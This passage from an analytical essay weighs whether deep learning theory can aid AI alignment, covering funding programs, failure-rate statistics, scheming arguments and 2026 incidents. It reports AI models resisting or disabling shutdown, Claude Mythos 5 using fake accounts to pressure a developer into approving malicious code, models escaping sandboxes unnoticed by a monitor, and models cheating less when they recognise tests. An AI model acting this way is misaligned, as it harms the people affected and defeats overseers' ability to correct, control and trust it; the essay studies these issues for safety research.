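Even a theorist who wanted to help a safety team would often lack the necessary information. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory partly because "nothing about the learning process is hidden", as researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss value. That is true for the people who run the training, but outsiders see little of how a leading company trains its models. When a company releases a model's parameters, outsiders can study the finished network, but they usually can't see the training data or the intermediate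 versions that would show how it developed.

Google DeepMind lists access to frontier models, their training data and large amounts of computing power among its team's advantages, and says that Lindsey's team benefits from being among the first to examine new models. Nanda's team, for example, searched the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found signs that the model sometimes recognized tests. The team writes that an obvious next step is to ask whether training rewarded this behavior and, if so, why. Some theorists have spent their careers on such questions about training dynamics, but they would need the transcripts to answer this one.

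Company researchers are also outsiders to other companies' models. Nanda's team at DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it that shutdown took priority over its task. It then always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification. Nanda's team could only speculate about the reason, because those models are closed.

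Outsiders can instead train an open model to show a behavior, such as recognizing tests, and study it there, knowing what they put in. But the behavior may differ from what a company's own training produces.

Few people could pass questions and results between theorists and safety teams. Simon and colleagues' paper has 14 authors, none of whom lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Interpretability has a better route because Nanda's team supervises outside researchers through the MATS mentoring program. In one such project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appears in all of its training data. They first tried removing the cue's direction from the gradients, which failed. They then removed the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning, which could prevent emergent misalignment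 without changing the data. A theorist with a safety application in mind would benefit from the same kind of supervision.

### Paying theorists to work on alignment

Two funding programs launched within weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, one for alignment research from many disciplines and the other for a theory of neural networks.

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, offered typical awards of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing resources. In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.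 The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded fewer than 8% of them, so a shortage of money was holding back at least some researchers who wanted to do this work.

The assessors scored proposals on actionability, relevance, feasibility, innovation and the strength of the team. Applicants who made the shortlist of 101 also worked with the institute on how their research would lead to safer AI. Theory conferences have no comparable requirement. The projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One team of economists is studying how choosing what an AI system remembers or forgets could influence its behavior.

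The Simons Foundation funds the other program, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, with up to $2 million a year for four years and a possible three-year extension. That is less than $120,000 a year for each of its 17 researchers. They plan to treat AI as a complex physical system and find the principles by which networks learn, reason and imagine. Harvard's Pehlevan Group (2025), in *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, says the members also want to improve networks, but the stated aims do not include safety.

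Surya Ganguli, director of the Simons collaboration, and Eva Silverstein, another member, also hold an Alignment Project grant. Current optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. With the grant, Silverstein and Ganguli will test it at larger scale and examine whether it can steer training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". If it can, developers will have gained some control over a model's inductive bias from theory. But to calculate the odds of getting an aligned model from a known distribution over parameters, someone would also have to know which parameters make a model aligned.

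The grant has led two established theorists to add a safety question to a project about optimization. It is unknown whether the answers will reach a safety team. The first grants were less than a year old in December 2026, and no developer has publicly credited either program with a change to its alignment work. Grants leave some of the old incentives in place, since a young researcher on a funded project still has to impress conference reviewers to get the next job. Computing power also does not replace a company's training records. The channel between laboratories and theorists may be the easiest of the missing ones to open, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon already back the Alignment Project and could share some data with its researchers.

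### Why finished answers go unused

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because safety teams do adopt useful work from outside, and pressure to fix a model gives them good reason to. Laboratories quickly took up sparse autoencoders, and the maximal update parameterization soon became a practical method. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked.

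Incentives therefore explain which questions theorists ask better than they explain why safety teams don't use the answers. Theorists studied the edge of stability because it was surprising, measurable and possible to analyze with the mathematics they had. Different rewards might have led them to another problem, but would not have made their results on this one more useful to safety teams.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests one exception. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explainability tools how they had chosen a method in a recent project, allowing several answers. Eighteen cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind the method. The survey was small and did not target safety teams. But if safety teams choose similarly, they will pick a weaker method that comes with software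 over a sound result that exists only as a proof. Writing the software would earn a theorist little credit with reviewers, and a safety team has no reason to write it before knowing the result is useful.

Fifteen of the 34 also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Teams can adopt an idea quickly only if they can test whether it works, and some theoretical results are much easier to test than others. If a theorist proved a limit on how fast models forget safety constraints, a team could fine-tune a few models, see whether any exceeded the limit, and start using the result within weeks. A proof that a model is honest on questions nobody can check would be more valuable, but no experiment could confirm its conclusion directly. The team would have to examine the proof's assumptions instead, which might take months, and a team working to a release schedule has little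 reason to start.

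## The view that theory and safety ask questions at different levels

Theorists and safety teams may want to know different things about the same network, in which case better rewards would not help. Learning mechanics describes averages, such as the loss at the end of training. A safety team wants to know whether a particular model will help someone make a pathogen, or what it will do when nobody is checking. These questions concern rare events, unfamiliar inputs and the model's goals, so a theorist can predict the average loss correctly and still be unable to answer them.

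### What a million clean tests show

Suppose a team runs a model through one million test episodes and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

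If a model completes a million test episodes without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, say 1 in 100 million. The test would then have a 99% chance of finding no failures, yet the model would still fail about ten times a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 100 million, the team would need 300 million episodes without a failure.

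A theory of average loss would not be enough to identify models that fail rarely. Suppose a failure adds 20 to the loss on the episode where it happens, and it happens once in 100 million episodes. It then raises the average loss by 0.0000002. Predicting a language model's loss to within 1% from first principles would be a major result, but the prediction would be too coarse to distinguish this model from one that never fails. Generalization bounds don't help either, because they also limit only the average error.

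Safety engineers in other fields define the conditions in which a system has to work, break them down into scenarios and analyze the hazards of each. They do not rely on counting failures, which would take too long. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) cites one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk. To establish that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a death.

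The limit of 3 in a million also assumes that the test episodes are a random sample of the episodes in use. Learning theory's guarantees make the same assumption, and Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if the model is used mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly. Say a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10 million episodes at the time of testing. A test of a million episodes has a 90% chance of including no such requests. If people's habits change and the share rises to 1 in 1,000, the model fails a million times a day, over 300 times the limit.

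The team can still put a weaker limit on the failure rate if it knows how much the inputs in use can differ from those in the tests. If no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the tested limit. In the example, $k$ is 10,000, so a limit of 3 in a million becomes 3 in 100. If an input in use could never have come up in the tests, $k$ is infinite and the tests provide no limit.

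Dietterich proposes collecting training data for every scenario, then proving a limit on how far the learned function deviates from a straight line between neighboring examples. Such a proof would give a safety team the worst-case guarantee it needs. But the methods for computing the limit may not scale, and two requests in English have no obvious midpoint. General-purpose AI also lacks a defined set of operating conditions, as Dietterich notes, so nobody can list all the scenarios.

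The problem is worse when a model can recognize tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running more tests that it can detect won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

### Whether training favors models that pretend

When tests cannot tell two models apart, a theory of inductive bias might show which one training is more likely to produce. Safety researchers have tried to reason this way about deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

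A deceptively aligned model looks exactly like an aligned one during training. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger concludes that how likely training is to produce a deceptive model depends on inductive bias. Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colors swapped. Color and shape fit the training data equally well, but networks consistently classify by color.

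Hubinger thought researchers understood these biases poorly, so he considered two possibilities. The first is that the outcome depends on the path training takes, in which case the question is which kind of model training reaches by the shortest and steepest series of improvements. Researchers who repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, on the same data found that the copies sometimes generalized alike and sometimes completely differently. The second possibility is that every path leads to the simplest model that fits the data. Grokking fits this picture, since the network eventually reaches the exact algorithm whatever it did earlier. So does a study which found that gradient descent reaches a given function with similar probability to drawing parameters at random and keeping those that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the second possibility.

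If training does find the simplest model, schemers may have an advantage. An aligned model needs the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. A schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends. The related counting argument is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behavior, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of this argument, though he admits it is "not especially principled". He thinks that because there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

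Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They used the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get the 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

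Only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost certainly have failed, yet it learned to add. Networks can also learn bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers trained networks to fit their training data while failing on new data. The resulting parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while the bad networks did little better than chance.

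Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if a falling die were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, it would often land on a corner. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less.

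The most common answer to Belrose and Pope is that they counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose a model is a program of 1,000 bits. A program that memorizes the training answers might need 600 bits to store them and could do anything with the other 400, so there are $2^{400}$ such programs. A program that uses the rule behind the answers might need only 50 bits. The other 950 do nothing and can take any value, so $2^{950}$ programs implement the rule. The memorizing programs compute far more functions, but the programs that generalize outnumber them by a factor of $2^{550}$. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a simpler specification leaves more bits free.

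Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They write that a network that overfits could return a constant on every new input, which is simpler than generalizing. But such a network would still have to store the training answers, so it would need more than 600 bits in the example above.

Carlsmith answered differently, with an analogy. Suppose someone ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We could reasonably guess that they ate at a Chinese restaurant. That guess would still be reasonable if we learned that they chose golf over the movies, even though the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses. Similarly, the finding that training avoids overfitting does not show that it avoids scheming. To show that, critics would have to name a property that gradient descent favors and schemers lack.

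Belrose and Pope suggest that neural networks have a bias against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed. This is the right kind of argument, but the bias may not be strong enough to prevent scheming. When auditors suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests, it misbehaved more often, which suggests that a large network can learn to make its behavior depend on such signs. This result doesn't show scheming, since the model may not have been pursuing a hidden goal.

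Experiments on weaker systems may not settle the matter either. One program, trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes corrected this, though countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes. One commenter on the post took this as evidence that counting the goals that fit the training data is a poor way to predict what training produces. Byrnes replied that a program this simple could not have schemed. A model that can scheme will do well in training whatever its goal, so moving the coin would not expose it.

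### What a theory would have to supply

In terms of bits, the dispute comes down to a difference. Let $g$ be the number of bits it takes to specify the intended goal, and $s$ the number of extra bits it takes to make a model that plans around its own training. If training samples programs evenly, then

$$\frac{\text{chance of a schemer}}{\text{chance of an aligned model}} \approx 2^{\,g-s}$$

If $g$ is 100 and $s$ is 60, schemers are about a trillion times more likely than aligned models, but if $s$ is 140, aligned models are more likely by the same factor. A theorist would have to know the difference between $g$ and $s$ to within a few bits, because an error of ten bits changes the odds a thousandfold. Nobody can estimate either number. Carlsmith suspects that the extra machinery ($s$) matters more than the simpler goal ($g$), which would favor aligned models. Byrnes argues that an AI powerful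 enough to worry about will have learned long-term planning anyway, so $s$ would be small.

The formula also relies on program length being the right measure of simplicity. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimizes any precise notion of complexity and, if so, whether that is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. Theorists have identified the bias precisely only in very specific settings. The choice of measure could reverse the answer, because a schemer might take few bits to specify but more computation to run. As Byrnes notes, it has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling.

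If the outcome depends on the path training takes, theorists would need to do more than compare finished models. They would need to know which abilities and goals appear first, and whether gradient descent can still replace a bad goal once the model understands that it is in training.

A theory would also need a definition of a goal that applies to a network's parameters or behavior. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks contain a separate part that holds a goal. In their view, people say a system has a goal when that neatly summarizes its behavior, and the way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behavior in its training data. They concede that this leaves open which of several conflicting patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

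Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% apply to somewhat different cases, but they still differ by a factor of 250. Both are personal judgments, and deep learning theory currently has no result that could show which is closer to the truth.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics cannot answer such questions by itself. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. In this analogy, physics is farthest from psychology, and biology connects them. They think mathematics has trouble with meaning for the basic reason that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

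On this plan, theory would help safety teams indirectly, through interpretability. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a concept or mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network and is active on only a small share of inputs. Learning mechanics could show when these assumptions fail. A team that monitors the feature OpenAI linked to emergent misalignment would then know in which models it could trust the monitor. But this only works if theorists and interpretability researchers both succeed, and theorists have not yet formally defined a feature, which is another problem on Simon and colleagues' list.

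Chan thinks the comparison raises expectations too high. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan writes that learning mechanics is not meant to explain which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit one rigorously. Even moderate versions of interpretability are more ambitious. Chan adds that a theory of this kind could achieve its own goals without being a theory of deep learning as a whole.

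There is at least one partial counterexample. Neel Nanda found the algorithm that small networks use for modular addition by reverse-engineering a trained network. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction to the infinite-width limit in which networks learn features, claims that an analysis of the infinitely wide version would have produced the same algorithm "for free". If so, theory can sometimes identify a specific mechanism. However, the task is tiny, and the theorists already knew the answer when they did the analysis. The introduction presents theory mainly as a source of simplified models that interpretability researchers can adapt, at least until they have something like physicists' standard model of particles and forces.

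Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on these limits, used the comparison to prewar physicists and the sun to defend this piecemeal approach. In the same comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he complained that Chan was lumping rough heuristics, small solvable examples, limits and experimental tools into a single verdict on theory.

Chan replied that those physicists already knew what the sun is made of and what powers it. But Chan does compare scaling laws to the statistical relationships astronomers had between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Theorists still have only a very rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems.

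Chan nevertheless wants much more investment in theory. He or she demands that any theory meant to explain a large part of deep learning offer either a clear new insight, as relativity and quantum mechanics did, or interesting experimental results. Even in a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan wrote that a theory of which features a network learns is far from established.

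The example of the sun may also make theory look more useful than it is, because a star's fate depends mostly on its mass, a single aggregate quantity. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* offers a more fitting comparison, between gases and metals. Almost any large collection of molecules can behave like a gas, whatever the details, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on flaws in that particular piece. A theory of averages may eventually predict dangerous behavior if it resembles gas pressure, but safety teams will have to inspect each model if it resembles fracture. Some evidence points to fracture. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on identical data generalized differently, and consistent emergent misalignment appeared in only 2 of 12 open models.

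### From data to internal structure

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call for a theory that directly addresses safety teams' questions. Developers align a model mainly by choosing its training data. The data shape the loss landscape, which guides training toward certain internal mechanisms, and these determine how the model behaves on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers cannot be confident a model is aligned until they understand all these steps, because two models with the same training loss can contain different mechanisms.

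Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory. It concerns Bayesian inference, which gives each region of parameter space a probability based on how well it fits the data and how large it is. Suppose one solution is simple but misaligned, and another is aligned but more complex. If the simple one has a loss that is higher by $a$ and a local learning coefficient that is lower by $b$, then after $n$ examples

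$$\ln\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{aligned})} \approx b\ln n - a\,n$$

With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 100$, the simple solution is more probable until $n$ reaches about 1.4 million. At one million examples the logarithm is about +380, and at two million it is about −550, so almost all of the probability shifts abruptly from the simple solution to the more complex one. Developers can therefore write a specification that gives aligned behavior the lowest possible loss and still get a simplified version of that behavior because they had too little data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers who compress a finished model to run on a phone also trade accuracy for simplicity, which could make this problem worse.

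A perfect schemer fits the training data as well as an aligned model does, so $a$ in the formula is zero and only $b\ln n$ remains. More data of the same kind then increases the preference for whichever solution has the lower coefficient. If that is the schemer, the developer has to change the kind of data, because adding more would favour the schemer further. Researchers can't tell from the theory which solution has the lower coefficient. They can estimate the coefficient of a trained network, but to compare a schemer with an aligned model they would first need one of each and a way to tell them apart.

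Developers also train networks with gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. This order matches the formula if longer training acts like more data, but the experiment covered only one narrow task. In the comments on Chan's partial retraction, one critic argued that the formula may fail for very large networks because the terms it leaves out could be bigger than those it keeps. A defender conceded that the theory does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize, but expected Bayesian probabilities to determine much of what training does.

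Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn to interpret the mechanisms inside a model and to shape them by designing patterns in the training data. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes both harder, since the model's own actions determine part of the data it learns from. Existing methods may also make only shallow changes, since other researchers have found that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning. A theory that could predict which changes will last would help a developer decide how to train a model, even if it could not predict the model's individual answers.

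### The case for a theory of data

Others think the missing piece is a theory of the data itself. The commenter who compared gases with metals takes the failure of existing theory on the best language models as a sign that the important complexity lies in the data. Similarly, understanding single neurons showed neuroscientists how much of the brain's complexity must come from how neurons are organized. In the commenter's example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out in advance from the tasks' loss functions alone. Without such a method, a theorist can hardly predict which behaviors fine-tuning will spread to which tasks.

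Chan doubts that the failure of one theory is a reason to expect success from another. The random-label experiments had already given theorists a reason to take the data into account. Chan adds that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues agree that both theories are necessary and count the study of data as part of learning mechanics. They hope that models learn mostly from a small set of statistics, which theorists could identify and put into their equations.

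The statistics that theorists have found in data so far are also averages. In many languages, word frequencies follow a power law, and images and sounds also show regular patterns across scales. Safety teams need finer distinctions. Presenting insecure code as educational was enough to prevent emergent misalignment, though the code and the word frequencies can be almost the same with or without that framing. A useful theory of data would therefore have to capture what a reader infers about the intent of the code's author.

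## The view that alignment practice can do without theory

On this view, a safety team doesn't have to know why a model misbehaves if it can catch the misbehavior and train it away. As long as each round of testing and repair leaves fewer failures, developers can manage without a theory of why the changes worked, so it isn't a problem that deep learning theory has little effect on alignment practice.

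### The argument from capabilities

The main precedent for this view is that developers made AI more capable with little help from theory. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers spent years writing expert knowledge into their programs before large-scale search and learning overtook them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who think alignment does need theory, cite the essay when they describe the opposing view, which is that machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of how a network's structure affects its generalization, so perhaps alignment can also progress without one.

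Sutton's essay supports this argument only weakly. He objected to building human knowledge of a subject, such as chess strategy, into a program. A theory of how networks learn is a different kind of knowledge, and the essay gives no reason to think it would be useless.

In 2022, some safety researchers argued more directly that proofs are unlikely to work better for safety than they have for improving deep learning. Attempts to improve deep learning this way have mostly failed, which the researchers took as a sign that networks don't lend themselves to proofs. They conceded that a usable theory would give firmer assurance than engineering can, but doubted that anyone would produce one, so they preferred methods that deliver results even though they leave more room for error.

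Critics reply that theory guided machine learning for decades and lost influence because neural networks performed better. A safety team might accept a less capable model if the team could analyze it, although a company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Critics also point out that people have predicted failures through argument. For example, researchers described models that behave well only under observation years before auditors found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when it couldn't recognize tests. But those researchers reasoned about goals and incentives and made little use of the mathematics of training.

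A more serious problem is that capabilities are easier to measure than alignment. An engineer who wants a lower loss can see right away whether a change worked, but a safety team's test score, like a reward model's score, is only a proxy for what the team wants.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

An incident in July 2026 provides a good test of the empirical approach. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately left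 internet access on, as it usually did in such tests, and has since changed that practice.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

By November, the models' measured behavior had improved. Anthropic put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released five months after Mythos 5, in 3.1%.

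This is the kind of progress that advocates of the empirical approach expect. But the comparison doesn't show what caused the fall, since the models differ in many ways. Before Mythos 5.2 came out, XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models more often detected that they were being evaluated.

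Anthropic's test measured how often a model chose to reach outside the sandbox. UK AISI tested how well models could escape if they tried, by asking them to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. The results appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

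Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better than earlier models at doing so unnoticed. As models get better at escaping unnoticed, developers rely more on having correctly measured how inclined the models are to escape.

### What made boilers safe

The machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin argues that society can't manage the risks of AI without a mathematical theory of deep learning. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) quotes Belkin defining theory as identifying "precise measurable quantities and mathematically describing their patterns", as physicists and engineers do, rather than proving theorems. Belkin thinks such a theory is within reach because deep learning's success depends on fundamental patterns in data, not on lucky features of particular datasets.

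This definition narrows the dispute. It would count as theory the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward-model overoptimization, even though they found the formulas by trial and error. Few engineers would object to more work of that kind. The sandbox results provide a measurable quantity but no pattern. No known formula connects the 3.1% rate to the training data or the size of the model, so Anthropic has to measure the rate for its next model rather than calculate it.

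Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue from history that engineers often need theory to keep a technology safe once they push it far beyond normal conditions. Tinkerers developed the steam engine, but boilers exploded as pressures and temperatures rose, and they say engineers eventually needed thermodynamics to make the boilers safe.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a steamboat explosion that killed ten people at Norwich in 1817. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and also called for longer-term research. Hoogland compares the committee to UK AISI, the valves to the guardrails on AI models, and the pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In this comparison, the theory has yet to be developed.

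The history of boilers supports only part of this argument. The committee already relied on some theory in 1817, but it was a theory of the strength of materials. It wanted safety valves to open at no more than a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in a test, and no more than a sixth of the pressure it should withstand by calculation. For a cylindrical boiler, the bursting pressure is roughly

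$$p = \frac{\eta\,\sigma\,t}{r}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the iron, $t$ is the thickness of the plates, $r$ is the boiler's radius and $\eta$ is the share of the plates' strength that remains at the riveted joints. Take a boiler 1.5 meters across, with plates 1 centimeter thick that tear at 300 megapascals. If the joints were as strong as the plates, it would burst at about 40 times atmospheric pressure, and the committee's rule would allow a working pressure of 6.7 times atmospheric pressure. But William Fairbairn's experiments, which began in 1838, showed that a joint with a single row of rivets kept only about 56% of the plate's strength. This reduces the bursting pressure to about 22 and the allowed pressure to 3.7.

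The French government needed to know how hot steam becomes at a given pressure, partly so that it could require boilers to have metal plugs that melted before the pressure became dangerous. The physicists Dulong and Arago measured this up to 24 atmospheres and published the results in 1830. Their work fits Belkin's definition of theory well, and they did it about twenty years before Clausius and Kelvin set out the laws of thermodynamics.

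Steam boilers were still exploding half a century after physicists had established the laws of thermodynamics. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. In Britain, steam users in Manchester had set up an inspection association in 1854. Inspectors and codes dealt with materials, plate thickness, joints, valves and testing. Thermodynamics helped with some of this, such as calculating how much steam a valve has to release. It also gave engineers a reason to raise pressures further, because hotter steam raises Carnot's limit on efficiency.

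Boilers therefore became safer mainly through inspection, testing and rules, backed by measurements and fairly simple mathematics. This history favors the empirical side, though it also supports Belkin's modest definition of theory. But boilers suited the empirical approach. Explosions were obvious, and investigators could examine the fragments. An accident destroyed a ship or a factory at most, and its lessons applied to thousands of similar boilers.

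Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear reactors, which support their case better. While building the first reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons in the pile as it grew layer by layer. They knew from theory how the measurements should change as the pile approached the size at which a chain reaction would sustain itself, so they could predict which layer would make this happen. A safety team has no comparable measurement to track as its company trains a larger model.

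### Whether failures will stay visible

The two sides disagree about whether dangerous AI failures will be as visible as a burst boiler, and whether developers will have time to correct them. If both are true, developers can keep testing and repairing, as boiler inspectors did. If not, they need some way to predict failures they haven't seen.

Some of the failures in 2026 were hard to see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no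 other case as serious. The company corrected its search without any theory, but for seven months it had overlooked a break-in that was in its own records.

Evaluators can also test at the wrong stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they happened much earlier. Apollo, which tests AI systems for developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, a remedy the empirical side can readily accept.

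It is harder to predict what a new model will do from experience with old ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely partly on the behavior of earlier models, but lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but calls Anthropic's judgments about risk thresholds "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks these judgments usually lead to good decisions, but is not convinced that the company's biology tests would catch a sudden leap in advance.

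### Tests that the model recognizes

The greatest threat to a method that depends on tests is a model that behaves differently during them. In December 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and can believe it is being tested without changing its behavior. The figure therefore doesn't show that the test results are wrong, but it does raise this concern about all but 4% of the runs.

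In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it thinks it might be in a test, so only the other 4% of runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. A million clean runs would then count as 40,000, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test would be about 75 in a million, rather than 3. Even that limit may be too low, because the runs in which the model suspects nothing may be unusual in other ways.

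It is still unclear how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a significant choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little indication of how much these choices changed or in which direction.

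*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model for general use. The experiment put models in a honeypot, an exercise that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the exercise belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, despite very low cheating rates on most of the honeypots. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, some of the improvement that developers measure between models may disappear outside tests.

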